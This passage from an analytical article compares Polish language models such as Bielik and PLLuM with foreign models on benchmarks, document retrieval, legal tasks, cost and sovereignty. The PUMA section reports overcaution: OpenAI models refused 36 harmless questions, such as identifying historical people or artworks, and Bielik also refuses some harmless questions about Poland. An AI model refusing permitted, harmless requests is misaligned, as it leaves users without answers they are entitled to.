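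That would require more parameters and far more text. A model with 110 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 90 times as much computing as Bielik 3.0. At the prices assumed above, the main training run alone would cost around 14 million dollars, nearly four times PLLuM's 2024 grant. A mixture-of-experts model would cost less to train because it would use only some of its parameters for each token.

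## What other tests of Polish show

Researchers were testing language models in Polish well before March 2026. When XYZ's interviewer brought up the Oxido report, Kondracki replied that there were already many benchmarks, including those from EuroEval, Poland's National Information Processing Institute (OPI PIB) and his own foundation, SpeakLeash. He conceded that Bielik does worse than the large models at highly literary writing, but said it often beats them in specialised tasks.

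Several of these benchmarks cover the same model families as the Oxido test. Their results are consistent with its results for Gemini but differ sharply for Llama and Qwen.

### Was it the first?

SpeakLeash and Cyfronet launched the Open PL LLM Leaderboard in 2024. Dadas, Grębowiec and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models*, describe it as mostly a collection of older classification tasks, plus a few simple questions with written answers. In a typical task, a model decides whether a customer review is positive or whether an online post is abusive. Bielik 3.0 scores 65.93 on the leaderboard, according to Ociepa and colleagues. Bielik models do particularly well when the question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Two of them rank third and fourth on one such task, according to the *Open PL LLM Leaderboard* page on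 Codesota, a website that collects benchmark scores. But Bielik's makers run this leaderboard and choose its tasks, so results from other teams are stronger evidence.

One of those teams, at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, published *LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues) in January 2025. The name is short for "LLMs behind the school desk". The team collected almost 19,000 questions from Polish national exams, some from school exams in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and others from vocational exams in fields such as mechanics and forestry. Each question has one correct option, and the researchers count the option that a model rates most probable as its answer. Random guessing would score about 25%.

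Mistral Large came first with 67.17%, followed by Llama 3.1 70B with 66.59%. Bielik 2.1 scored 57.52%, the best result for a model with fewer than 15 billion parameters. It did much better in the Polish language exam for eighth-graders, scoring 72% against 62% for Mistral Large and 63% for Llama. Pupils averaged 62%, although their marks also covered open questions that the models did not have to answer.

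Jassem and colleagues call their work "the first comprehensive benchmark for the Polish language at this scale". Many tests, including the Oxido test, can be called the first of their kind if the description has enough qualifiers.

In his summary, Jeleśniański writes that his study stands out because both the prompts and the answers were in Polish, but the questions in LLMzSzŁ are also in Polish. In his full report, he gives a better reason, that the prompts were open-ended and people judged the answers. This also had a precedent in a Polish version of Chatbot Arena, the voting site whose method Jeleśniański decided against. Dadas and colleagues list the Polish version among the benchmarks that grew out of the work on Bielik.

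None of the earlier Polish tests on their list had people grade open-ended answers from the public chatbot pages that ordinary users visit. Jeleśniański had tried something similar in his pilots, so the 2026 test may have been the first full-sized one of this kind. Such a test can show whether a chatbot writes a tactful email, which an exam with four options cannot.

### How PLCC marks an answer

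PLCC, the Polish linguistic and cultural competency benchmark, is the most useful comparison because it tests knowledge of Poland directly and Jeleśniański compares his results with it. Dadas and three colleagues at OPI PIB published it in March 2025. They wrote 600 questions, 100 in each of six categories: history, geography, culture and tradition, art and entertainment, grammar, and vocabulary. Most Poles could answer some of the questions, while others concern the culture of one region or an ethnic minority.

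About half the questions are closed. A model may have to choose an option, match two lists or pick out the items that meet a condition. The other questions usually need a one-sentence answer containing particular facts. Most prompts also include an instruction to answer briefly and add no comments.

Each question is put to the model separately, without the hidden instructions a chatbot's maker would add, and the model runs at temperature 0, the least random setting. A program then prepares the answer for marking by deleting everything except letters and digits, converting letters to lower case and reducing each word to its base form. The last step is necessary because Polish words change their endings so much. Warsaw is "Warszawa" as the subject of a sentence, "Warszawę" as the object and "Warszawie" after the word for "in", so a program that looked only for "Warszawa" would reject many correct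 answers.

The program then applies one or more of four kinds of rule:

- An include rule requires certain words or phrases. It can accept alternatives, such as a king's name with or without his number.
- An exclude rule forbids certain words or phrases.
- An order rule requires words to appear in a given sequence, going by where each one first occurs.
- A pattern rule looks for strings of a certain form. It works on the original answer, before the program has simplified it.

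An answer earns one point if it satisfies every rule for that question, and otherwise zero.

In an invented example, the question is "Which of these cities lie on the Vistula: Kraków, Poznań, Toruń, Warsaw? List them from the river's source to its mouth. Give only the names." The correct answer is Kraków, Warsaw, Toruń. An order rule for those three names and an exclude rule for Poznań are enough to check it.

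| Answer | Order rule | Exclude rule | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisła płynie przez Kraków, Warszawę i Toruń. | Met | Met | 1 |
| Kraków, Toruń, Warszawa | Broken | Met | 0 |
| Kraków, Warszawa | Broken | Met | 0 |
| Kraków, Warszawa, Toruń. Poznań leży nad Wartą. | Met | Broken | 0 |

The first answer means "The Vistula flows through Kraków, Warsaw and Toruń". The program turns it into "wisła płynąć przez kraków warszawa i toruń" and finds the three cities as the fourth, fifth and seventh words. They are in the right order, so the answer passes even though the model wrote a sentence instead of a list. The second and third answers show that a mostly correct answer scores zero.

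The last answer is also correct. It adds the true detail that Poznań lies on the Warta, which a human rater might well have liked, but it gets zero because it contains a forbidden name.

Such mistakes in marking seem to be rare. The same institute later used very similar rules in *PUMA*, a benchmark with images, sound and documents. Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues (2026) checked by hand every answer that the program had rejected in four runs of 600 questions each. They found that 17 of the rejected answers were correct, between 0.5% and 1% of the questions in each run. That is far too few to explain a 20-point gap between two models.

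Pattern rules suit questions about the form of words. If a question asks for three Polish words ending in "arz", such as "piekarz" (baker), the rule can count the matches and check each one against a dictionary, so made-up words score no points. A pattern rule could also catch the missing capital letter in "pomorze", which several tools missed in the Oxido test. The other rules could not, because the program converts everything to lower case before applying them.

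### The 2025 results

Dadas and colleagues tested more than 30 models in the versions available at the end of 2024. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Art | Culture | Geography | Grammar | History | Vocabulary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 89 | 86 | 67 | 84 | 80 | 81.33 |
| Bielik 2.3 (11B) | 58 | 61 | 68 | 49 | 76 | 61 | 62.17 |
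| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 56 | 57 | 74 | 57 | 73 | 43 | 60.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 25 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 54 | 36 | 39.17 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 22 | 9 | 27 | 27 | 30 | 16 | 21.83 |

An experimental Gemini came first with 83.00. Only DeepSeek-V3, with 69.17, beat Bielik among the open-weight models.

Bielik scored 40 points more than Mistral 7B, a slightly newer version of the model Bielik was built from. Bielik is also larger, but size explains little of the difference, since Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model, Nemo, scored only 23.00. This is the best evidence in these tests that training on Polish text worked.

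Bielik's lead over the giant Llama is much less certain. It comes to 13 questions, 373 correct answers against 360. If the 600 questions are a sample of all those the researchers might have written, a score near 60% has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 600) ≈ 0.02,

or two percentage points. The lead is about that size, so calling it a tie would be fairer. A tie was still remarkable for Bielik, as Llama had about 36 times as many parameters. Its lead of 23 points over Qwen is far too large to put down to the choice of questions.

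The Polish training helped most in vocabulary, which includes idioms, dialect and slang. Bielik beat Llama by 18 points in that category but lost by 8 points in grammar, its weakest category. The grammar questions cover parts of speech, phonetics and rhetorical figures as well as spelling. A model can probably learn regional words from a large amount of Polish text, but that may not teach it to name the parts of a sentence. Bielik also did poorly when Jeleśniański asked it to correct a text, which fits its weak grammar score, although correcting a text is a different skill from knowing the rules.

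### The leaderboard in 2026

Ociepa and colleagues report that Bielik 3.0 scores 71.83 on PLCC. That is nearly 10 points more than version 2.3 and would have put it ahead of every open-weight model in the 2025 table. But the best commercial models improved faster. Codesota's *PLCC*, a copy of the leaderboard, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 97.0 and Gemini 3.0 Pro second with 95.8. GPT-5.4 has 92.2, GPT-5 Pro 91.0 and Grok 4 90.5. The best score was still 97 in May, according to Codesota's *Polish, measured honestly* (2026).

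Bielik's gap to the best model grew from 21 points to 25. Its wrong answers fell from 227 to 169, while the best model's fell from 102 to 18. The VAT question in Jeleśniański's pilot had shown the same pattern on a tiny scale.

The PLLuM scores come from a 12-billion-parameter version, not the 8x7B model in the Oxido test. Codesota's *PLLuM-12B-nc-chat-250715* lists scores of 73 in history, which ranked 82nd of 165 models, and 52 in grammar, which ranked 105th, so grammar was a weak spot for this model too.

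On 9 March, the day the Oxido report went online, Jeleśniański looked up the PLCC ranking. Google's models were on top, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed by OpenAI's, led by GPT-5 Pro, and Grok. He pointed out the similarity to his own ranking, and it does support him, because Gemini also comes first on PLCC, which has no human raters.

PLCC also weakens Kondracki's objection about the configuration of Bielik's chatbot. Its questions go directly to the model, not through a chatbot, and Bielik 3.0 still scores 25 points lower than Gemini. At least part of the gap must therefore come from the models themselves. But PLCC measures knowledge of Poland and of the rules of Polish, so it gives little indication of how well Bielik would write an email with better settings.

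The benchmark may soon be too easy to separate the best models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro already has a perfect 100 in geography and in culture and tradition.

### Why Llama and Qwen swapped places

Qwen came second in the Oxido test and Llama third. On the PLCC leaderboard of 9 March, Jeleśniański found both in "relatively distant positions". In Codesota's copy of the leaderboard, neither family appears in the top twenty for history, geography, or culture and tradition. In the 2025 results, Bielik 2.3 easily beat Qwen 2.5 and was level with the largest Llama, but in the Oxido test, Bielik 3.0 finished at least 1.28 marks behind both Qwen and Llama.

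Jeleśniański thinks some models are good at everything, while others do best at everyday tasks that call for sensible prose. PLCC tests knowledge of short, often very specific facts, so it would not measure what the second group does well.

Older benchmarks also differ on how Polish models compare with foreign ones. Llama 3.1 70B beat Bielik 2.1 by 9 points on LLMzSzŁ, but Llama 3.3 70B lost to Bielik 2.3 by 13 points on PLCC, published only two months later. Dadas and colleagues noticed that Qwen 2.5 fell below their expectations on PLCC, though it usually did well on other Polish benchmarks. Those other benchmarks mostly test general knowledge and standard language tasks, often translated from English.

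Even before the Oxido test, the rankings of Llama and Qwen depended on the choice of questions. Both models did well on Polish-language tasks that needed general ability and badly on those that needed knowledge of Poland. Much of the Oxido test needed general ability. For example, a model can advise a manager about a late employee without knowing Polish proverbs.

DeepSeek shows the opposite pattern. A variant of DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 94 in geography and 90 in history on PLCC, but DeepSeek came eighth in the Oxido test, mainly because of its answers to the work questions. This fits the idea that the two tests measure separate abilities.

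Some of the Oxido results do not fit this explanation. Qwen should have struggled with current facts about Poland and done well on the sales email, but it did best on the facts and only moderately well on the email. DeepSeek did very badly on the facts despite its PLCC scores.

Web access could account for the results on facts, since the PLCC questions test what a model can answer without it. But Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok could presumably search too. Search should help most where a model's memory is poor, so it is a better explanation for Qwen catching up with those three than for Qwen overtaking them. It cannot explain why Llama did best at correcting a Polish text, because no web page contained the answer.

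Newer model versions are another possible reason. The 2025 figures are for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, while Jeleśniański tested Qwen 3.5 Plus and Llama 4. Qwen 2.5 had room to improve in Polish. Dadas and colleagues print an answer from the smallest version they tested to a question about avoiding colds and flu. It recommended a "vakcynering" against combs to reduce the risk of tuberculosis, and finished in English. Larger versions made fewer such mistakes.

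This explanation is less convincing for Llama. PUMA includes Llama 4 Maverick, which got 21 of 100 picture questions right on Polish history and culture, 19 on contemporary life and 26 on geography. A large Qwen 3.5 model got 51, 40 and 51. Picture questions are harder than written ones, so both models would probably score higher on a written test. Still, these results don't suggest that Llama 4 had become strong on Polish topics, though Qwen may well have improved a good deal.

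The order of the answers in the raters' files may also have affected the marks for Qwen and Llama. But the two models had already changed places between earlier benchmarks without human raters, so the reversal could have happened without an order effect.

Strict marking is a weaker explanation than it looks. Suppose a question requires three facts and a model knows each with probability 0.9. It earns the point in 73% of cases (0.9³), while a model that knows each with probability 0.8 earns it in only 51%. All-or-nothing marking therefore turns a 10-point gap in knowledge into a 22-point gap in scores. This makes Llama and Qwen look further behind, but the model that knows more still scores higher.

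The most likely explanation is that the two tests measure different abilities and that web search helped somewhat on the factual tasks. A few simple experiments could test this. New raters could mark the 240 saved answers in a shuffled order. With nothing else changed, a clear drop in the scores of Qwen and Llama would suggest that the original order had helped them. The PLCC questions could also be put to the public Qwen and Meta AI chatbots, once with search and once without. If both scored far higher with search, their weak recall of facts about Poland would matter much less to ordinary users than the leaderboard suggests. Running the Oxido tasks on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 would show how much the newer versions had improved.

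Jeleśniański could also test his explanation with the marks he already has for each task, by comparing tasks that require knowledge of Poland with tasks that would be much the same in any country. If his explanation is right, Qwen and Llama should do relatively better on the second group.

### PUMA: pictures, sound and documents

PUMA, which OPI PIB published in August 2026, extends the PLCC approach beyond text. It has 900 tasks split evenly across nine categories, three each for images, sound and documents. In one task, a model has to name eight Polish soups from photographs. In another, it has to identify who built a medieval castle shown in a lithograph and when the Kingdom of Poland took it over. Others involve transcribing a noisy recording, reading handwriting or copying data from an invoice into a fixed format. As in PLCC, an answer earns one point or none.

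Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 79.7%. No single OpenAI model could take every part of the test, so the researchers paired GPT-5.5 with an audio model, and the pair scored 63.9%. The pair lost some points by refusing to answer 36 of the 600 questions in the categories that test knowledge and understanding. OpenAI's models often would not identify people or works of art, even historical ones. Evidently they, like Bielik, refuse some harmless questions about Poland.

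The two Polish models could not process sound, so they were tested only on the six categories with images and documents. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100 in each category, with three other models for comparison.

| Model | History and culture | Contemporary life | Geography and environment | Reading text | Questions about documents | Extracting data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
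| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 83 | 85 | 81 | 83 | 79 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 51 | 40 | 51 | 78 | 78 | 35 | 55.5 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 15 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-PLLuM 12B | 18 | 18 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9.7 |
| LLaVA-Bielik 11B | 11 | 15 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7.0 |

Dadas and colleagues also calculated a score with partial credit. Both Polish models averaged 21.9 on it, against 90.6 for Gemini, so the strict marking is not the main reason for the low scores.

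LLaVA is a method for connecting an existing language model to a component that processes images. Another team had used it to add image processing to Bielik 2.6 and to a 12-billion-parameter PLLuM. Dadas and colleagues describe the resulting models as among the first attempts to train image-processing models for Polish. The Oxido test used different models.

Image processing was probably the main obstacle. The two Polish models could hardly read text from a page, and that result doesn't measure how well they understand typed text. On the three sets of pictures, which depend more on knowledge of Poland, LLaVA-PLLuM got 48 of 300 right and LLaVA-Bielik got 37. Mistral's model, which has about twice as many parameters, got 39. The Polish models therefore did about as well there as a larger European one, though all three did badly.

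Wilkowski concludes that adapting a model to Polish culture is not enough, which is fair for models that have to interpret pictures. PUMA is much weaker evidence than PLCC about the written Polish of Bielik or PLLuM. But it adds support for Gemini's first place, because Gemini led in kinds of task that neither PLCC nor the Oxido test included.

### The "best language for prompting"

OneRuler, a benchmark presented at a conference in October 2025, tests how well models find information in very long texts in 26 languages. On average, the models did slightly better in Polish than in the others. The press soon called Polish the best language for prompting AI, a few months before it dismissed Polish AI.

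Marzena Karpińska, one of the researchers, told the Polish Press Agency it was untrue that Polish is superior for AI prompting and said "we have not researched this at all". Science in Poland's *Polish language not ‘superior’ for AI prompting, researchers say* reported that the difference between Polish and English was not statistically significant.

The main task was to find particular sentences hidden in a book, but each language had a different book. Polish had the third volume of the novel *Nights and Days*, English had *Little Women*, and Spanish had *Don Quixote*. Karpińska said the choice of books could explain the small Polish lead. A fairer comparison would use translations of the same book, though even a clear win for Polish in that test would not show whether models built in Poland are any good.

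## What small Polish models are built to do

The makers of Bielik and PLLuM object to the Oxido test's settings and lack of web access, and they also say it did not cover what their models are for. Kondracki told XYZ that both are "more B2B than B2C", meaning that their main customers are businesses rather than consumers. He described Bielik as a compact model for sensitive data in Polish that works best on a company's own server. The PLLuM expert in the same article said PLLuM is mainly meant to run on local infrastructure, including in public administration, and that users should train it further for particular jobs.

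A hospital, for example, may be unwilling to send patient records to an American company to be summarized. It can keep the records in-house by running an open-weight model on its own machines. The model needs to read Polish documents accurately, which it can do without having memorized *Pan Tadeusz*.

The Oxido results are weak evidence about this kind of work, because the user supplied a document in almost none of the twenty tasks. Other evidence shows who uses the Polish models and how well they work with documents.

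### Who uses them

When XYZ asked for business examples, Kondracki named "Proste Pismo" ("Plain writing"), an application that runs on Bielik and dates from Poland's presidency of the European Union. He listed the Ministry of Finance, the Social Insurance Institution (ZUS) and the banks Pekao and Credit Agricole as users. It is unclear from the English text whether they use this application or Bielik more generally. A commentator in the same article writes that Polish banks use Bielik because it keeps data on their servers, but names no bank.

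PLLuM's uses are better documented. In August 2026 the deputy minister for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, and Szymon Łukasik of NASK briefed journalists on a new assistant for officials. Rzeczpospolita's report on the briefing, *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników. „Musi być już precyzyjny”* (2026), also lists places that already use the model.

| User | Model | Use | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
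| Ministry of Digital Affairs | PLLuM | Assistant for officials, in a pilot since July 2026 | The ministry and NASK |
| mObywatel, the government's app for citizens | PLLuM | Answering questions | Rzeczpospolita, after the briefing |
| Ministry of Development and Technology; Poznań; Łódź | PLLuM | Not specified | Rzeczpospolita, after the briefing |
| Gdynia | PLLuM | Handling citizens' enquiries | Rzeczpospolita, after the briefing |
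| Międzyzdroje | PLLuM | Analysing documents and extracting data | Rzeczpospolita, after the briefing |
| Lubuskie province | PLLuM | Internal processes | Rzeczpospolita, after the briefing |
| Ministry of Finance; ZUS; Pekao; Credit Agricole | Bielik | Possibly "Proste Pismo" | Kondracki only |

The digital ministry is the only user whose account appears here, and it is not a neutral customer because it also paid for PLLuM's development. There may be many more users, since anyone can install an open-weight model without telling its makers. Kondracki cites more than 400,000 downloads of Bielik models in March and two million overall. Those figures show interest, but one company can download a model many times without ever using it.

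The officials' assistant should eventually find the legal basis for a decision, write notes with sources and remove personal data from documents. Standerski said that testers enter a legal problem, receive two or three versions of an answer and pick the one closest to the actual law. Even the best of these answers can still be wrong. When removing personal data, an early version of the assistant deleted every date in a document, including the date of issue. NASK says a September update made this function significantly more accurate.

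By late September the search, comparison, summary and anonymisation functions were ready for use, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Asystent AI pomoże urzędnikom w prawie. Pierwsze moduły są już gotowe* (2026). When the newspaper asked NASK what share of the assistant's legal answers were correct, NASK described how it measures quality but gave no figure. So there is good evidence that at least one ministry uses PLLuM, but not of how often the model's legal answers are correct. Standerski says the official who signs a document remains responsible for it.

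### How a model answers from documents

Standerski said the assistant could already cite a regulation that had come into force the day before. No one could retrain a language model that quickly. A system can keep up with the law by finding the relevant documents first and giving them to the model along with the question. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Smits and Walkowiak (2026), in *Evaluating Cost-Efficiency of LLMs in a RAG Setup on Polish Wikipedia*, used a typical version:

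1. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages. A small model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The same model turns the user's question into a list of numbers, and the program finds the 100 passages whose lists are closest to it.
3. A second small model, the reranker, reads each of these passages together with the question and keeps the ten most relevant. This is slower but more precise than comparing lists.
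4. The program puts the ten passages and the question into a prompt, with instructions to use only those passages and cite them.
5. The language model writes the answer, or replies that it could not find one.

A common way to compare two lists is to multiply them number by number and add up the results. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose a question about VAT on bread becomes (0.8, 0.6), a passage on food taxes (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on parking fines (0.8, −0.6). The scores are

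0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for food taxes, and

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = 0.28 for parking fines,

so the program picks the passage on food taxes.

*Comparison of Large Language Models Supporting the Polish Language* (Blachnik and Chmielewski, 2025) notes another advantage for institutions, which is that the system can limit its search to documents the user has permission to read. A model trained on all the documents could not easily keep them apart in this way.

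RAG suits small models because the documents supply facts that the models lack. But a correct answer depends on both the search and the model. If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model then uses it correctly 90% of the time, only 81% of the answers are right. NASK therefore measures the search and the answers separately.

### Wikipedia, manuals and statistics

Smits and Walkowiak gave all seven models the same passages for each of their 1,000 questions. GPT-4o then compared the answers in pairs, first on factual correctness, then on completeness, how well they followed the instructions, and clarity. It judged each pair five times, making 105,000 judgments in all, and the majority decided. A rating of 1 is average.

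| Model | Parameters | Rating | Memory (GB) | Energy per question (joules) | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM-70B | 70B | 1.29 | 131.4 | 21,580 | 255 |
| PLLuM-12B | 12B | 1.27 | 22.8 | 3,520 | 235 |
| PLLuM-70B, 8-bit | 70B | 1.21 | 69.9 | 63,052 | 223 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 11B | 1.06 | 20.8 | 10,235 | 670 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 4.6B | 0.80 | 8.9 | 4,166 | 386 |
| PLLuM-70B, 4-bit | 70B | 0.73 | 40.8 | 43,080 | 83 |
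| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 0.63 | 8.6 | 4,299 | 173 |

PLLuM-12B practically tied with the version almost six times its size, while using about 84% less energy and running on one data-centre chip instead of two. This is good evidence for the part of the makers' reply that says a much larger model may add very little once the facts are in the prompt.

The energy saved over a million questions is about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large house might use in a year, so the financial saving is modest. The lower memory requirement probably matters more to a town hall, because it determines what hardware the town hall has to buy.

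The 8-bit and 4-bit versions store each parameter less precisely to save memory, a technique called quantisation. The 4-bit PLLuM-70B still needed more than four times as much memory as Bielik 4.5B but scored lower. Both compressed versions used more energy than the original, probably because the software had to convert the numbers back while running. An institution with limited hardware would have done better with a small model than with a heavily compressed large one.

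The comparison provides much less evidence about how Polish models perform against foreign ones. The 70-billion-parameter model is also a PLLuM, and the only foreign model was Google's tiny Gemma. Only Bielik 4.5B and Gemma are close enough in size for a fair comparison, and their ratings imply that Bielik should win about 56% of the time. But Bielik's answers were more than twice as long, and models acting as judges tend to favour long answers. Smits and Walkowiak told GPT-4o, the judge, not to do this, but such an instruction may not remove the tendency completely.

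By the same ratings, PLLuM-12B should beat Bielik 2.6 in about 55% of comparisons. Bartanowicz and Jassem (2026), in *Evaluation of Two Leading Polish Language Models in a Real-world RAG Scenario*, got the opposite result with a 12-billion-parameter PLLuM and an older Bielik, version 2.3. They used the technical documentation of a low-code platform, which is software for building applications with little programming. They scored the answers and had several evaluators compare them in pairs, and Bielik's were consistently more accurate and relevant. Encyclopedia articles and software manuals are very different, so which model is better may depend on the documents, and an institution choosing between the two should try both on its own files.

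Blachnik and Chmielewski compared Polish models with a range of foreign ones. They hid ten figures in long extracts from reports by Poland's statistical office and asked the models for each one. They tested every combination of 11 text lengths and 11 positions for the figure, 121 in all. NeuralDaredevil, a modified Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, performed best. PLLuM-12B and Bielik 2.3 made nearly twice as many errors, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 made about twice as many as those two Polish models.

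Much of the gap between the Polish models and the higher-ranked ones may come from one sentence, which stated that a figure had risen "from 17.1% to 21.9%". When asked what the figure had risen to, Bielik answered 17.1% every time, but it made no other mistakes. Many of the other models also got this question wrong. Ten questions are too few to rank models, and the conditions differed, since Bielik's longest texts were only half as long as the longest ones for PLLuM and NeuralDaredevil. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a Polish model reads Polish documents better. A small model with an American base did at least as well, although Blachnik and Chmielewski themselves write that foreign open-weight models typically lack adequate support for Polish.

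All three studies used older versions of Bielik, and none included the PLLuM 8x7B from the Oxido test.

### Does a tuned Bielik beat GPT-5 on Polish law?

Kondracki made the stronger claim to XYZ that a version of Bielik trained further by Gaius-Lex "outperforms GPT‑5 in Polish legal tasks". Gaius-Lex, a Kraków company founded in 2024, sells an AI platform for legal research and drafting, according to its entry in Stanford CodeX's directory of legal technology.

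Kondracki did not say which test he meant. It may be Gaius-Lex's *Polish Legal RAG Leaderboard*, which compares models on three kinds of task. In the first, models classify the source of a text fragment. In the second, they answer a legal question from the passages provided, and GPT-4o grades each answer from 0 to 2. The third is harder and includes resolving contradictions between rules and deciding whether a hypothetical situation meets the legal conditions.

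The leaderboard only weakly supports Kondracki's claim. The company that runs it also competes in it, and the only one of its own models it describes there, version 0.8, is based on Llama 3, not Bielik. Gaius-Lex also notes that GPT-5-nano sometimes returned an empty answer. GPT-5-nano is the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, so beating it would be much less impressive than beating the full GPT-5.

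The claim could still be true, because a small model with extra training on one kind of legal question can beat a general model on such questions, especially when the prompt includes the relevant passages. But without a named test and published scores for both models, it is only a maker's claim about its own product.

The results of an independent test were less encouraging. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, with and without retrieved documents, on tasks from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models did reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions about procurement law, but none passed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment. They made things up, cited the wrong provisions and argued poorly.

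So neither Bielik nor its much larger rivals had a special advantage on the hardest part of the exam. The researchers also found that AI judges often gave different marks from the official examiners. Both the Gaius-Lex leaderboard and the Wikipedia study used GPT-4o as a judge. The problem is probably worse for legal reasoning than for short factual questions, where GPT-4o can check an answer against a passage.

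### Control, skills and independence

Magryś, of Cyfronet, told Rotkiewicz in an interview published online in December 2026 that organisations lose control of data they send to the cloud. He thinks one reason to build Bielik and PLLuM is that Polish companies can run them in their own server rooms.

But a company can also run Qwen or Llama in its own server room, and both finished far ahead of the Polish models in the Oxido test. If the data never leave the building, the model's country of origin makes little difference to their confidentiality. Jeleśniański says he may use Qwen and Llama in some of Oxido's own products for this reason, though he adds that Chinese solutions in general "do not yet inspire a high level of trust".

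The Polish models' low ranking has a partial defence, which is that they are small enough to run on much less hardware. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes of memory, so a model with 400 billion parameters, about the size of the largest Llama 4, needs around 800 gigabytes. That would take nine of the 96-gigabyte chips that Smits and Walkowiak used. Bielik fits on one of them with plenty of memory left over, and Kondracki says that a compressed version now runs on a laptop with a graphics chip.

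The real alternative to Bielik for a small office is therefore a small foreign model, and the Oxido test did not include one. In other tests, Bielik 2.3 easily beat a much larger Qwen on PLCC, but a newer and smaller Qwen reasoned much better than Bielik. Kondracki says that Bielik also does significantly better on PLCC than OpenAI's open-weight models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters. This advantage would help an office whose staff ask about Polish customs or idioms, but it would matter less in a RAG system, where the documents supply most of the knowledge.

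Running any model locally makes little sense for some tasks. Kondracki concedes that a company that only wants ten documents summarised would find it easier to use OpenAI or Anthropic than to buy a server and set up Bielik. Renting one data-centre chip around the clock at 3 dollars an hour costs about 2,200 dollars a month, the price of roughly 110 chatbot subscriptions. A cheaper consumer card can run Bielik, but someone still has to maintain the system.

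PLLuM may have an advantage in how its makers obtained their data. Łukasik says that NASK builds the model in line with copyright law and the EU's AI Act, and gets some of the data through agreements with the owners. This may reassure public offices. But the advantage is only partial, because NASK had no control over the data used to train the foreign models that PLLuM is built on.

The same dependence weakens any claim that the Polish models free the country from foreign suppliers. Both teams also use American chips, and Bielik's team has organised training sessions for developers with Google. When XYZ raised the risk of a takeover by big tech, Kondracki replied that sovereignty does not mean disconnecting from everyone. He described it as "operating on your own terms", with Bielik on one's own machines for sensitive data and Microsoft or Google for amusing pictures. Running Qwen on one's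 own machines would also meet that definition, since its maker cannot switch off a downloaded copy.

The maker of a downloadable model could stop releasing new versions. Poland would then need people who know how to improve an existing model or train a new one. According to an XYZ commentator, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI argued at a meeting in Poland that building models creates skills in the domestic market. The commentator compares this to engines, writing that someone who can build one can also modify and run other people's. Kondracki worries that big technology companies will hire these specialists away, and says that ambitious projects at home give them a reason to stay.

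Qwen's high score does not refute this argument, because people don't learn to train a model by downloading a finished one. But the value of these skills is hard to estimate, and neither Kondracki nor the commentators give figures for how many specialists the projects have trained or kept in Poland. The teams have also learned more about adapting models than about building them from scratch.

### A top-tier model or many specialised ones

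Magryś compares Bielik and PLLuM to forklifts and the American models to container ships. Both can move a ream of paper, but their designers had different loads and customers in mind. He thinks Poland should build smaller models for specific tasks, such as working with text in particular European languages or with specialist terminology.

Jeleśniański also wants Europe to have a state-of-the-art (SOTA) model. In his summary, he writes that "without a European SOTA model, there will be no sovereign AI". He argues that everyday requests matter because they determine whom people will pay 20 dollars a month. Small Polish models do not solve this problem, because a ministry can use a local PLLuM for its files while its staff and most citizens still use American products for everything else.

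Mistral has since tried to fill the gap with Large 4, which it presented in October 2026. Benchmark.pl's *Europa wkracza do wyścigu AI na serio. Mistral pokazał Large 4* (2026) describes it as a very large model that also works with input other than text and should compete with the best American models. Jeleśniański tested the older Mistral 3, so his results cannot show whether Large 4 meets his condition. A commentator in XYZ proposes that EU countries develop large models together and that each country also build smaller ones of its own.

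After the Polish models' poor results on PUMA, Wilkowski asked whether it might be better to develop models for niche tasks in Polish administration, science and heritage than to keep working on general-purpose ones. Bielik's makers are doing both. According to eGospodarka.pl, they want to offer companies a set of models for different jobs, but they are also working on one with more than 100 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that model would need over 200 gigabytes of memory and would no longer fit on a laptop or one of those 96-gigabyte chips.

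PolDense, a recent family of Polish models, fits Wilkowski's suggestion well. *Powstała nowa rodzina polskich modeli językowych do wyszukiwania informacji* (Nauka w Polsce, July 2026) describes the models, which only search for information and do not write answers. Their developer, OPI PIB, says the version with 1 billion parameters leads the Polish Information Retrieval Benchmark. The institute's own researchers created that benchmark, so an outside test would be more convincing. But a better search model can help whichever language model writes the answers, and an office could use PolDense with PLLuM, Bielik or Qwen.
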